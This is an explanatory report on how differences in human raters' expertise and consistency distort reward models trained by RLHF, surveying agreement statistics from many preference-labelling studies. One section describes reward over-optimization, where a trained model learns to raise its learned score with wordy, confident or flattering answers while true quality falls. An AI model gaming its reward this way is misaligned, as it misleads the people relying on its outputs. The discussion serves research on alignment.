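# How differences in teachers' expertise distort reward functions learned from human preferences

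## How does a reward model learn from people's comparisons, and what does it assume about them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks for which nobody can write down exactly what a good output is. Researchers first used it on simulated control problems and video games, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. This report calls the people who give the judgements teachers; other works call them annotators, labellers or raters. A training run usually needs more judgements than one person can give, so developers employ many teachers. These teachers differ in what they know, and each knows some parts of the task better than others. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) points out that the usual training method ignores both kinds of variation, because it treats all the judgements as coming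 from one person whose reliability never changes.

### From a pair of outputs to a trained system

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the process into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on sample answers until it can follow instructions. They then collect comparisons from teachers and use them to train a reward model, which gives any output a score. Finally, the language model answers a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

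In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example of a real comparison from PRISM. This dataset contains conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, said that its information might be out of date and recommended checking a recent source. The teacher preferred GPT-4's answer. That choice is a preference label, a record of which of two outputs is better, without the reason for it. Some developers ask for more detail, such as a rating from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but according to Lambert they commonly reduce the rating to a plain choice before training.

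Developers ask for comparisons because, as Liu and colleagues note, people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that produces a single number. They then train the model on the teachers' comparisons until it tends to give higher numbers to the outputs that teachers chose. The trained model can also score outputs that no teacher has seen.

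### The formula and the loss

Learning scores from choices requires some theory of how choices arise from scores. The standard theory supposes that every output has a true reward, which nobody observes, and that a teacher picks the output with the higher reward most of the time but not always. For two outputs A and B, the probability that the teacher prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

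Here r(A) and r(B) are the true rewards of the two outputs, and the difference between them is the reward gap. The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to", and e is the base of natural logarithms. The rationality parameter β describes how reliably the teacher picks the better output. At β = 0 the teacher picks either output with equal probability, and as β rises the teacher makes fewer mistakes. Researchers call a person who chooses according to this formula Boltzmann-rational. When β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952.

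Suppose that A is better than B by a reward gap of 1. A teacher with β = 0.2 picks A only 55% of the time, which is hard to tell from guessing. A teacher with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. The size of the gap matters as well, since even a poor judge can see a large difference more often than a small one:

| Reward gap | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
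| 0.5 | 52% | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 55% | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 60% | 88% | over 99% |

The reward model is an attempt to recover r from the labels. Write its estimate as r̂, and write P̂ for the formula above with r̂ in the place of r. Training then searches for the r̂ that makes this cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu) \in D} \big[\, \mu(A)\log \hat P(A \succ B) + \mu(B)\log \hat P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

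D is the collection of labelled pairs. The label μ is 1 for the output the teacher chose and 0 for the other, so only one of the two terms counts for each pair. That term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the teacher's choice. The lower this probability, the more the pair adds to the loss and the more strongly training shifts the scores towards the teacher's view.

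The equations depend only on differences between rewards, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. β and the reward gap appear only as a product, so a teacher who picks the better output 73% of the time could have β = 1 with a gap of 1, or β = 0.5 with a gap of 2. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) proves that a learner can compare several teachers' β values by giving them the same pair, but cannot find the values themselves unless it already knows the gap.

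### Where the single teacher comes in

Researchers usually avoid this difficulty by fixing β in advance. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) includes β = 1 as a baseline because other researchers so often assume it. Lambert's presentation of the reward model leaves β out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. The single-teacher assumption is that all labels come from one person with a fixed β.

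The usual loss uses the same β for every teacher. It sums over pairs and their labels without recording which teacher gave each label. Suppose the reward model currently scores A one point above B, and a teacher prefers B. With β fixed at 1, this label adds 1.31 to the loss, whoever gave it. If P̂ used each teacher's own β, the label would add 0.80 if it came from the teacher with β = 0.2, who is nearly guessing, and 3.05 if it came from the teacher with β = 3, who is a good judge.

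A reward model can still rank outputs correctly when its developers assume the wrong β. If every teacher had a β of 0.5 on every question and the developers assumed 1, the model would, given enough labels, learn each reward gap at half its true size. The problem becomes serious when β differs from label to label, because no single rescaling can then correct the learned rewards.

### Reliability that depends on the question

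One fix is to give each teacher their own β, and Liu and colleagues list several studies that do so. But a single β per person can't represent expertise that varies by subject. A nurse may compare two answers about drug doses with β = 3 and two database queries with β = 0.2, while a programmer does the reverse. If the two outputs always differ in reward by 1 and each teacher sees both kinds of question equally often, each picks the better output about 75% of the time, so a model with one β per person would treat them as the same.

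Daniels-Koch and Freedman therefore replaced the number with a function of the two outputs under comparison:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(A,B)\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The β-function β(A,B) is high for comparisons that the teacher judges well and low for those the teacher judges badly. Each teacher has a separate β-function, and the learner receives only the teachers' labels, not their β-functions.

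Inter-teacher variance is the difference in reliability between teachers. For the same pair A and B, the nurse's β-function and the programmer's return different values. Intra-teacher variance is the difference in one teacher's reliability over time or across subtasks (parts of a task, or subject areas, that require their own knowledge). The β-function captures variation across subtasks but does not take time as an input, so modelling a teacher who tires during a shift or improves with practice would require another variable. Reliability may also depend on the type of feedback requested. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) treats one person as likely to have different β values for different types, such as comparing two behaviours and demonstrating one.

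*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes three nested models. In the first, all teachers share one β; in the second, each teacher has their own fixed β; in the third, each teacher's β changes with the context. Each successive model is more realistic but has more unknowns to estimate from the same labels.

In all of these models, r is the same for every teacher. Daniels-Koch and Freedman define expertise as the ability to assess behaviour reliably by one's own underlying preferences, and by using a single r, they assume that all teachers share those preferences. Expertise then means the ability to judge a comparison correctly by a shared standard, though teachers may not share one.

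### Four causes of the same disagreement

If a second teacher had seen the two answers about South Africa and chosen "Jacob Zuma", the dataset would contain two opposite labels for the same pair and no record of why the teachers disagreed.

The teacher may have slipped by reading too fast or pressing the wrong key. A fixed β describes this kind of random error. Such slips are equally likely on any two comparisons with the same reward gap, and as labels accumulate, correct choices outnumber them by a predictable margin.

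Or the teacher may know nothing about South African politics but judge recipes and cover letters perfectly well. Because this error varies by subtask, describing it requires a β-function. The teacher's choices about South African politics will stay near chance, rather than approach 95% correct, no matter how many more labels the teacher provides.

A third teacher might consistently prefer short, confident answers, whether or not they are true. Lambert lists several consistent biases in preference data: toward long answers, certain formatting, replies that flatter the user or agree with them, and answers that merely begin well. A β of zero or more cannot represent such a teacher, because it implies that the teacher picks the better output at least half the time, and a biased teacher can pick the worse one most of the time. A negative β on the affected comparisons could represent this. Daniels-Koch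 and Freedman's definition permits a negative β, though the β-functions of their simulated teachers are positive everywhere. If all the teachers share a bias, they will agree with each other and be wrong together, so high agreement is poor evidence that the labels are correct.

In a value disagreement, teachers want different things and neither is mistaken. For example, two answers may both be correct, but one adds a warning to check a recent source. One teacher finds the warning responsible and another finds it a waste of time. Their reward functions r differ, and no adjustment of β can reconcile them. Liu and colleagues argue that the hard question in this case is whether the reward model should estimate an average of what people want, a separate reward for each group or person, or some compromise. Lambert still considers it an open question whether developers treat disagreement between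 teachers as noise or as a signal.

In practice, the remedies conflict. Collecting more labels helps with slips but not with bias. Giving less weight to a teacher who disagrees with the others makes sense if that teacher lacks the relevant knowledge, but if the teacher has different values, it discounts a legitimate view.

### Why errors in the reward model matter so much

Small errors in a reward model do more harm in reinforcement learning than in ranking a few answers, because the algorithm searches for whatever scores highest, including outputs that score highly by mistake. Over-optimization is training so hard against a learned reward that the score rises while true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized system does get better at earning the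 score, but the score no longer tracks what people wanted. Lambert's examples include wordy, confident answers that help nobody and rare words that happen to raise the score. Developers limit the effect by penalizing the model for drifting too far from its starting version, but he considers it unavoidable in principle because the reward is always an estimate.

In a 2022 experiment that Lambert reproduces, Bai and colleagues split a set of preference labels in two, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. The test probably understates the problem, because it detects only errors that differ between the halves. A bias common to the teachers would be in both halves and would raise both scores together.

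### Where human labels still enter

Human comparisons are no longer the only training signal for language models, and in some areas they are no longer the main one. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer or runs the code and no reward model is needed. For many other tasks, a language model compares answers in place of a human teacher, or grades them against a rubric, a checklist for the particular prompt. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from an AI grader costs less than a cent.

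Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, while academic studies find that AI-made preference labels perform about as well. This is a practitioner's reading of an industry that publishes little about its data, and he says nobody has properly studied the best balance of human and AI labels across a broad range of tasks. Liu and colleagues, who approach the subject from statistics, also see a role for human feedback. Automatic checks work only where someone can verify an answer objectively, which leaves out helpfulness, tone and much of safety. AI graders have their own biases, so many systems keep some human supervision as an anchor. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Since he also lists human biases, his claim that human labels have little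 bias is best read as meaning that they have less than AI labels.

Lambert describes an arrangement in which developers send most comparisons to an AI grader and a selection of difficult ones to people. Human teachers then see fewer pairs, and for a larger share of those pairs, a correct choice is likely to depend on specialist knowledge.

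## How much do teachers differ in how reliably they judge?

Nobody can observe a teacher's β, and most comparisons have no known correct answer, so researchers give the same comparisons to two people and count how often they choose the same output. In studies of language-model outputs since 2020, two people have typically agreed on 60% to 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

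Guessing produces less agreement when there are more options, so researchers often correct for chance agreement. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible above chance, so 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. With two equally common options, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46.

### The early studies

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, hired teachers through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The teachers saw four outputs at a time and picked the most cheerful continuation of a story or the best summary of a Reddit post. To check the labels, the researchers took 100 comparisons that five teachers had each answered, and two of the researchers labelled them as well. The two researchers agreed with each other on 62% of story continuations and 61% of summaries. Pairs of teachers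 agreed on 38% and 46%, and a researcher and a teacher on 44% and 38%. (The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates between researchers and teachers. The appendix lists all three kinds of pair with margins of error, so it is probably the better guide.)

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), the researchers gave new teachers paid training, in which they sometimes learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept teachers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. On pairs of summaries from one model, teachers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures don't show that the teachers judged as well as the researchers, because the teachers were selected partly for agreeing with them. The researchers also left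 out comparisons in which either person had no preference, which probably raised both figures.

Agreement varied widely around these averages. The least proficient teachers agreed with researchers on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, while the most proficient agreed with them on about 85% of the easiest. But the researchers' agreement with each other also rose from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, so difficulty may account for much of the teachers' range. After discussing the comparisons, the researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time.

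In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) instead selected crowd workers by spot-checking how well they wrote and how interesting their conversations with the model were, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. They did not filter workers by the quality of their labels. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers agreed about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor. The researchers suspected that this sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model predicted its labels less well than those in the full test set.

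Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, compared teachers only with other teachers. About 40 contractors had passed a screening test that partly measured how well they recognized harmful outputs. They agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening did not raise agreement.

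In the table, the last column gives kappa on the assumption that guessers would pick each option equally often.

| Study | Who and what | Options | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two researchers, summaries | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two teachers, summaries | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researcher and teacher, summaries | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
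| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers, summaries | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two teachers, summaries | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researcher and teacher, summaries | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researcher and crowd worker, dialogue | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two screened teachers, mixed tasks | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two unscreened teachers, mixed tasks | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |

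*Active teacher selection for reward learning* summarizes the 2020 and 2022 studies as showing that annotators and researchers disagree 23% to 37% of the time. The endpoints are correct, with 23% coming from Stiennon and colleagues and 37% from Bai and colleagues. But the description does not fit Ouyang and colleagues, whose 23% to 27% is disagreement among teachers. Stiennon and colleagues' 23% also slightly understates disagreement, because it covers only summaries from a single model. They estimated 27% for the labels that trained the reward model.

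### From agreement to accuracy

It is tempting to read 27% disagreement as a 27% error rate. But if a pair has one better output, two people can agree because both are right or because both are wrong. If the first is right with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, and their errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{agree}) = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Two teachers who are each right 84% of the time agree on 0.84 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.16 = 73% of pairs. An expert who is right 95% of the time and a novice who is right 76% of the time agree on 0.95 × 0.76 + 0.05 × 0.24, which is also 73%. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether two teachers are equally reliable or one is an expert and the other a novice.

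| Agreement | Accuracy of each, if both are equally good | Accuracy of the second, if the first is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 75% | 64% |
| 67% | 79% | 69% |
| 73% | 84% | 76% |
| 77% | 87% | 80% |

With a third teacher, agreement rates can reveal how reliable each teacher is. Suppose teacher A agrees with B on 73% of pairs and with C on the same share. If B and C also agree on 73%, all three are right about 84% of the time. If B and C agree on only 64%, A is an expert who is right about 95% of the time, and B and C are novices who are right about 76% of the time. This works only if the dataset records who gave each label, the errors are independent and the teachers do better than chance. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate each teacher's reliability from patterns of this kind in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, and point out that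 the usual training methods treat a 3-to-2 vote the same as a 5-to-0 vote.

Teachers' errors can sometimes be treated as roughly independent. Stiennon and colleagues found that a single teacher agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three teachers agreed with them 77% of the time. If every teacher and researcher were right 83% of the time and erred independently, a single teacher would agree with a researcher 72% of the time. The majority of three teachers would be right 92% of the time and would agree with a researcher 78% of the time, close to the 77% observed.

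In the 2019 study, researchers' and teachers' errors look independent for story continuations but not for summaries. If a person who misses the best of four outputs is equally likely to choose any of the other three, the agreement rates on story continuations imply that researchers were right 78% of the time and teachers 56%. With independent errors, a researcher and a teacher should then agree 47% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues measured 44%, with a margin of five points. For summaries, the same calculation predicts 52%, but they measured 38%. The teachers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, as people do when they share a standard or a mistake. The researchers suspected that some teachers shared a shortcut, favouring summaries that copied whole sentences from the post because copying is quick to check.

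Poor teachers can look reliable when they share a shortcut, because it makes them agree more often. Suppose that on 40% of pairs two teachers both pick the longer answer, and that the longer answer is better in half of those pairs. On the remaining pairs, each judges independently and is right 70% of the time. They will agree on about 75% of all pairs, although each is right on only 62%.

Expertise in different subjects has the opposite effect. The nurse and the programmer from the previous section are each right about 75% of the time but agree on only 55% of pairs, because on any given pair one of them is nearly guessing. Applying the formula for two equal teachers would give an accuracy of 65% for each, which is too low.

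How often teachers agree depends on the pairs they compare, even if their skill never changes. Two teachers with β = 1 agree on 53% of pairs when the reward gap is 0.5 and on 79% when it is 2. The same teachers will therefore disagree more when comparing outputs from two similar, capable models than when comparing a good model with a bad one.

### Agreement in later datasets

The wording of the question also matters. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed on 69.0% of pairs when asked which answer was more helpful and on 66.5% when asked which was safer, but on only 61.7% when asked for one overall preference. The single question probably leaves each teacher to decide how to weigh safety against helpfulness. For *RMB* (2024), a test set for reward models, students agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. The two projects differ on which judgement was harder, so neither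 seems to be harder for teachers in general.

*HREF* (2024) is a benchmark of how well models follow instructions. Its teachers first had to label at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly. Such a test removes careless people but does little to identify who can judge hard pairs. Four people then labelled each pair, and the researchers compared each person's choice with those of the other three. Agreement averaged 67.0% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

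MultiPref is better for studying differences in expertise. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it contains 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts (people with a graduate degree in the relevant field) from a pool of 227 people. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.268 over all these labels, weighted so that opposite strong preferences count as a worse disagreement than opposite slight ones. That is low agreement, but the figure pools experts with crowd workers, so we can't tell from it which group disagreed more.

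Zhang and colleagues also counted the pairs on which teachers preferred different answers, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. The counted pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs with three to five teachers each. These shares are hard to compare with agreement rates because they grow with the number of teachers. Two teachers who are each right 84% of the time disagree on 27% of pairs, but among four such teachers, at least two disagree on 50%.

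Specialists seem at first to do far better in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 40,476 samples labelled by more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, programming questions to people who had worked as software engineers, and questions in other languages to fluent speakers. The weighted kappas were 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for other languages, compared with 0.896 for general questions.

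However, these figures cover only the labels left after filtering. For every sample, Wang and colleagues kept only the three labels that agreed most, and they dropped the sample if even those three were far apart. They report 0.878 for HelpSteer2 after the same filtering. When Zhang and colleagues put all the labels back, they got 0.389. Part of the difference may come from the type of label, since Zhang and colleagues used separate helpfulness scores and Wang and colleagues used direct comparisons. But a procedure that removes disagreement will produce high agreement with almost any teachers. If three amateurs agreed on a sample and a lone specialist did not, the filter would have discarded the specialist's label.

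Crowd workers without such a filter look much noisier. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people rated 900 answers from AI assistants, with about five people rating each answer. One person agreed with the average of the others at 0.320 on alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, while the language model o3 reached 0.583 with the human average. The researchers tended to side with o3 when they looked at cases where it disagreed with the crowd workers, and they suspected that the workers lacked knowledge or had spent too little time. Similarly, Bai and colleagues had found that their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did. The model had learned from crowd workers' labels, but training on many people's choices averages out some of their individual mistakes.

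### Do experts agree more with each other than novices do?

A fair comparison requires experts and novices to judge the same outputs. The early studies meet this condition if the researchers count as experts, but their results differ. In 2019, researchers agreed with each other far more than teachers did. In 2020, after careful training, the two groups had nearly equal agreement rates, at 73% and 72%. The researchers' advantage in the first study may have had little to do with subject knowledge, since judging a summary of a Reddit post takes hardly any. They had written the instructions and knew what they meant by a good summary. A few weeks of training can pass on that kind of expertise, but not the professional knowledge of a nurse.

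The best evidence on subject knowledge comes from medicine. HealthBench is a set of health conversations in which physicians decide whether an AI system's answer meets a stated criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, given by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Most cases had only two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases. Because 77% of the verdicts were "met", two physicians who answered at random in that proportion would still agree 65% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is a little under 0.4. That is lower than for the screened contractors of 2022, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

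Physicians also disagree when they diagnose patients instead of judging chatbots. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall but only 48% on borderline abnormal cells. In trials of psychiatric diagnoses, kappa was between 0.60 and 0.79 for some conditions and 0.28 for major depression. Radiologists disagree in roughly 30% to 40% of cases. Expertise does not guarantee agreement when the evidence is borderline or the categories are loosely defined. In HealthBench, disagreement varied less by specialty. Physicians split on 20.8% of family medicine cases, 24.1% of emergency medicine cases and 25.0% of ophthalmology cases. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between any two specialties.

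Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while the criterion accounted for 15.8% and everything else for 81.8%. When they removed the votes of seven unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

The 2.4% measures leniency, or how readily a physician says "met" across all cases, so it doesn't show that physicians are about equally reliable. A physician who ignored the answers and said "met" at random 77% of the time would look average on this measure. Differences in β, especially between subjects, would show up in the 81.8%, mixed with slips and with cases that are hard for everyone.

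They also tested directly whether physicians disagreed less when judging their own specialty and found no effect. But HealthBench does not reveal each physician's specialty, so they had to guess it from the cases the physician graded most often. That specialty made up only about 42% of a typical physician's cases, and they acknowledge that the test could easily have missed a real effect.

The clearest positive result was that physicians disagreed more often about conversations that lacked context or contained an ambiguous phrase. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Uncertainty in medicine itself did not raise the odds. Even missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but a developer can fix it without finding better physicians.

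## How much does one teacher's reliability change across subtasks and over time?

A single average for the nurse in the earlier example would hide the gap between her skill with drug doses and her skill with database queries. To find such differences, researchers need labels from the same person on several subtasks and trusted answers to check them against. It is easier to show a person the same item twice and count how often the label stays the same. Researchers call this intra-annotator agreement, or self-agreement. Low self-agreement rules out high accuracy, but high self-agreement doesn't prove it, because a teacher who always prefers the longer answer will repeat the same mistakes.

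### The same people on different tasks

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, gave 16 crowd workers four well-established language research tasks. The workers decided whether a message was offensive, whether a text was positive, negative or neutral, whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it, and whether an expression such as "it" referred to anything. The researchers chose 50 items for each task because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. Two weeks later, the workers labelled the same items again. The last column of the table gives kappa, calculated as in the earlier table.

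| Task | Possible labels | Agreement with others | Self-agreement | Kappa for self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 68.3% | 74.4% | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 63.6% | 69.2% | 0.54 |
| Does one sentence follow? | 3 | 58.6% | 72.6% | 0.59 |
| Does "it" refer to anything? | 2 | 76.2% | 80.5% | 0.61 |

Overall, workers changed 26% of their own labels and disagreed with each other on 33% of items. Much of the disagreement between workers may therefore come from each worker's own inconsistency rather than lasting differences between them.

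Self-agreement varied by 11 percentage points between tasks, partly because the tasks offered different numbers of labels. Offensive language had the second-highest self-agreement before correction for chance, but the lowest after it. In pairwise tests, the only statistically significant difference in self-agreement was between sentiment and the "it" task.

The workers' personal averages ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Since each person relabelled 200 items, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points, so these people were almost equally steady. Their expertise could still differ by task, because the nurse and the programmer would also have equal personal averages. Differences between task averages aren't evidence of differing expertise either, because a task that confuses everyone also has a lower average. Researchers would have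 to show that some people are steadier on one task and others on another, which they can't do with only averages by task and by person.

The same annotators can also be better at judging one quality of an answer than another. In *Play Favorites* (2025), an in-house team scored language models' answers on several qualities, and a separate team with more expertise and training rescored 210 of the answers. The first team's scores matched the second's 91% of the time on average, and more than 84% of the time for every quality. If agreement on the weakest quality was close to 84%, errors there were nearly twice as common as on average. These figures are for the whole team, after the researchers had removed people who repeatedly failed attention checks, so the gaps were probably wider for some individuals.

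Annotators seem to agree more easily about the form of an answer than about its content. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were in form and in meaning. The correlation between two annotators' ratings was 0.69 for form and 0.45 for meaning, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs in the same order. These were ratings of similarity, not preference. The researchers attribute the lower correlation to subjectivity, but meaning also takes more knowledge to judge.

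A single expert can also be more consistent on one subtask than on another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared an expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made weeks or months apart. The expert divided the texts in similar places each time (kappa 0.47 to 0.73) but often labeled the parts differently (kappa 0.17 to 0.29).

### The same comparison, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the most direct repeat test of preference labels. Participants compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on stored personal information about them. Ten participants came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). Each person was choosing the answer they would rather receive themselves, so differences in values between people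 cannot explain the changes.

Participants chose the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better" (46 comparisons) and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better" (29 comparisons). A higher rate for "much better" answers makes sense, since a teacher with a fixed β is also more consistent when the reward gap is large. But with so few comparisons, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

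Self-agreement sets an upper limit on accuracy. The earlier formula for agreement between two people also fits one person who judges a pair twice without remembering the first choice. If the person is equally accurate both times, self-agreement of 68% means an accuracy of either 80% or 20%. A teacher with 20% accuracy usually makes the same mistake twice. Average accuracy could therefore be far below 80%, but it can't be higher, even if accuracy varies from pair to pair. The limit would be somewhat higher if some of the 24 failures were changes from a preference to "about the same", because those are not reversals.

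A teacher can change an answer even when their reliability stays the same. A teacher with a constant β of 1 who judges pairs with a reward gap of 1 would repeat only 61% of choices. The participants' 68% self-agreement is therefore compatible with a constant β. Self-agreement also cannot distinguish a poor judge (a low β) from one who is nearly indifferent between the options (a small reward gap).

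To detect change over time, researchers would have to compare a teacher's early labels with later ones, or vary the interval between sessions. Abercrombie and colleagues describe two earlier studies that varied the interval, one from a few minutes to a few days and the other from a week to a month. In both, people contradicted themselves more often after longer intervals. Their standards may have drifted, but they may also have remembered their earlier answers less well, which would lower self-agreement even if their judgement had stayed the same.

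Few researchers collect the data needed to measure how much one teacher's reliability changes. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics and found 56 that reported self-agreement, over half of them about machine translation. In many of the 56, annotators saw the repeated items within a single session, when they could still remember their answers.

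Abercrombie and colleagues also hoped self-agreement would help explain why labels vary. In their theory, people with different values should disagree with each other but agree with themselves, while an ambiguous item should produce both kinds of disagreement. To test this, two researchers classified the disputed items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The classes did not predict either kind of agreement. The researchers also had trouble agreeing on the classes, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47.

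Developers can make their labels more consistent by discarding weak preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the "much better" comparisons, 291 of 821 judgements, because self-agreement was low. This probably removed many inconsistent labels, but it also removed the close comparisons, which are where a reward model can learn the most from a good judge.

### Conflicting ratings of similar prompts

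Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many RLHF labels do not record a preference. They draw on survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A model with a fixed β treats these answers as noisy reports of a real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this interpretation for someone who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts, but not for someone who has no preference.

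Researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets whose scales run to 100: PRISM, where people rate answers from language models, and PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. A program found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and the researchers called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

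Both figures probably overstate the problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers as well. In the other 70 or so, the person had rated two different answers to the same question and may have had good reason to rate them differently. The paper also reports a median inconsistency rate of 56% among PRISM annotators, but that figure seems to come from a much wider pool of about 44,000 pairs, many of which probably compare answers from different models.

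The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In one pair about pupils' records at a named school, the second prompt asked for more personal details than the first, and people rated it 23 points higher on average. Anyone who noticed the difference and moved their rating by 15 points counted as inconsistent.

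Better evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where a person rated the same answer from the same model more than once and changed the score by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 89 and then 15 to an accurate explanation of a rule in geocaching, a treasure-hunting game. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. They examined only inconsistent ratings, so the cases show that large swings happen but not how often. Ratings can also change without affecting preference labels, since a person who scores everything 20 points lower on a bad day still ranks the answers in the same order.

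The three remaining pairs in PluriHarms made the same request in different words. On these, 16.7% of rating pairs differed by more than 30 points. The share was 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two about finding weaknesses in software, and 24% for two about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. Recognizing that the wordings are equivalent requires technical knowledge for the last two subjects, so uneven expertise would produce this pattern. However, nearly everyone rated the Goldman Sachs questions harmless, which left little room for inconsistency.

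### What filtering out inconsistent people changed

To study how inconsistency affects group judgements, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes of harm, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

$$\text{Inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of that person's ratings}}$$

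A ratio of 1 means that a person's ratings of prompts on one theme, such as privacy, are as scattered as an equally large random set of that person's ratings. Most people's ratios averaged below 1.

The less consistent people, whose ratio was above the median, rated prompts as less harmful than the people below it did, by 13.19 points on average. The correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Random error around a shared view should have given both groups about the same average, so Ghafouri and colleagues call the inconsistency directional.

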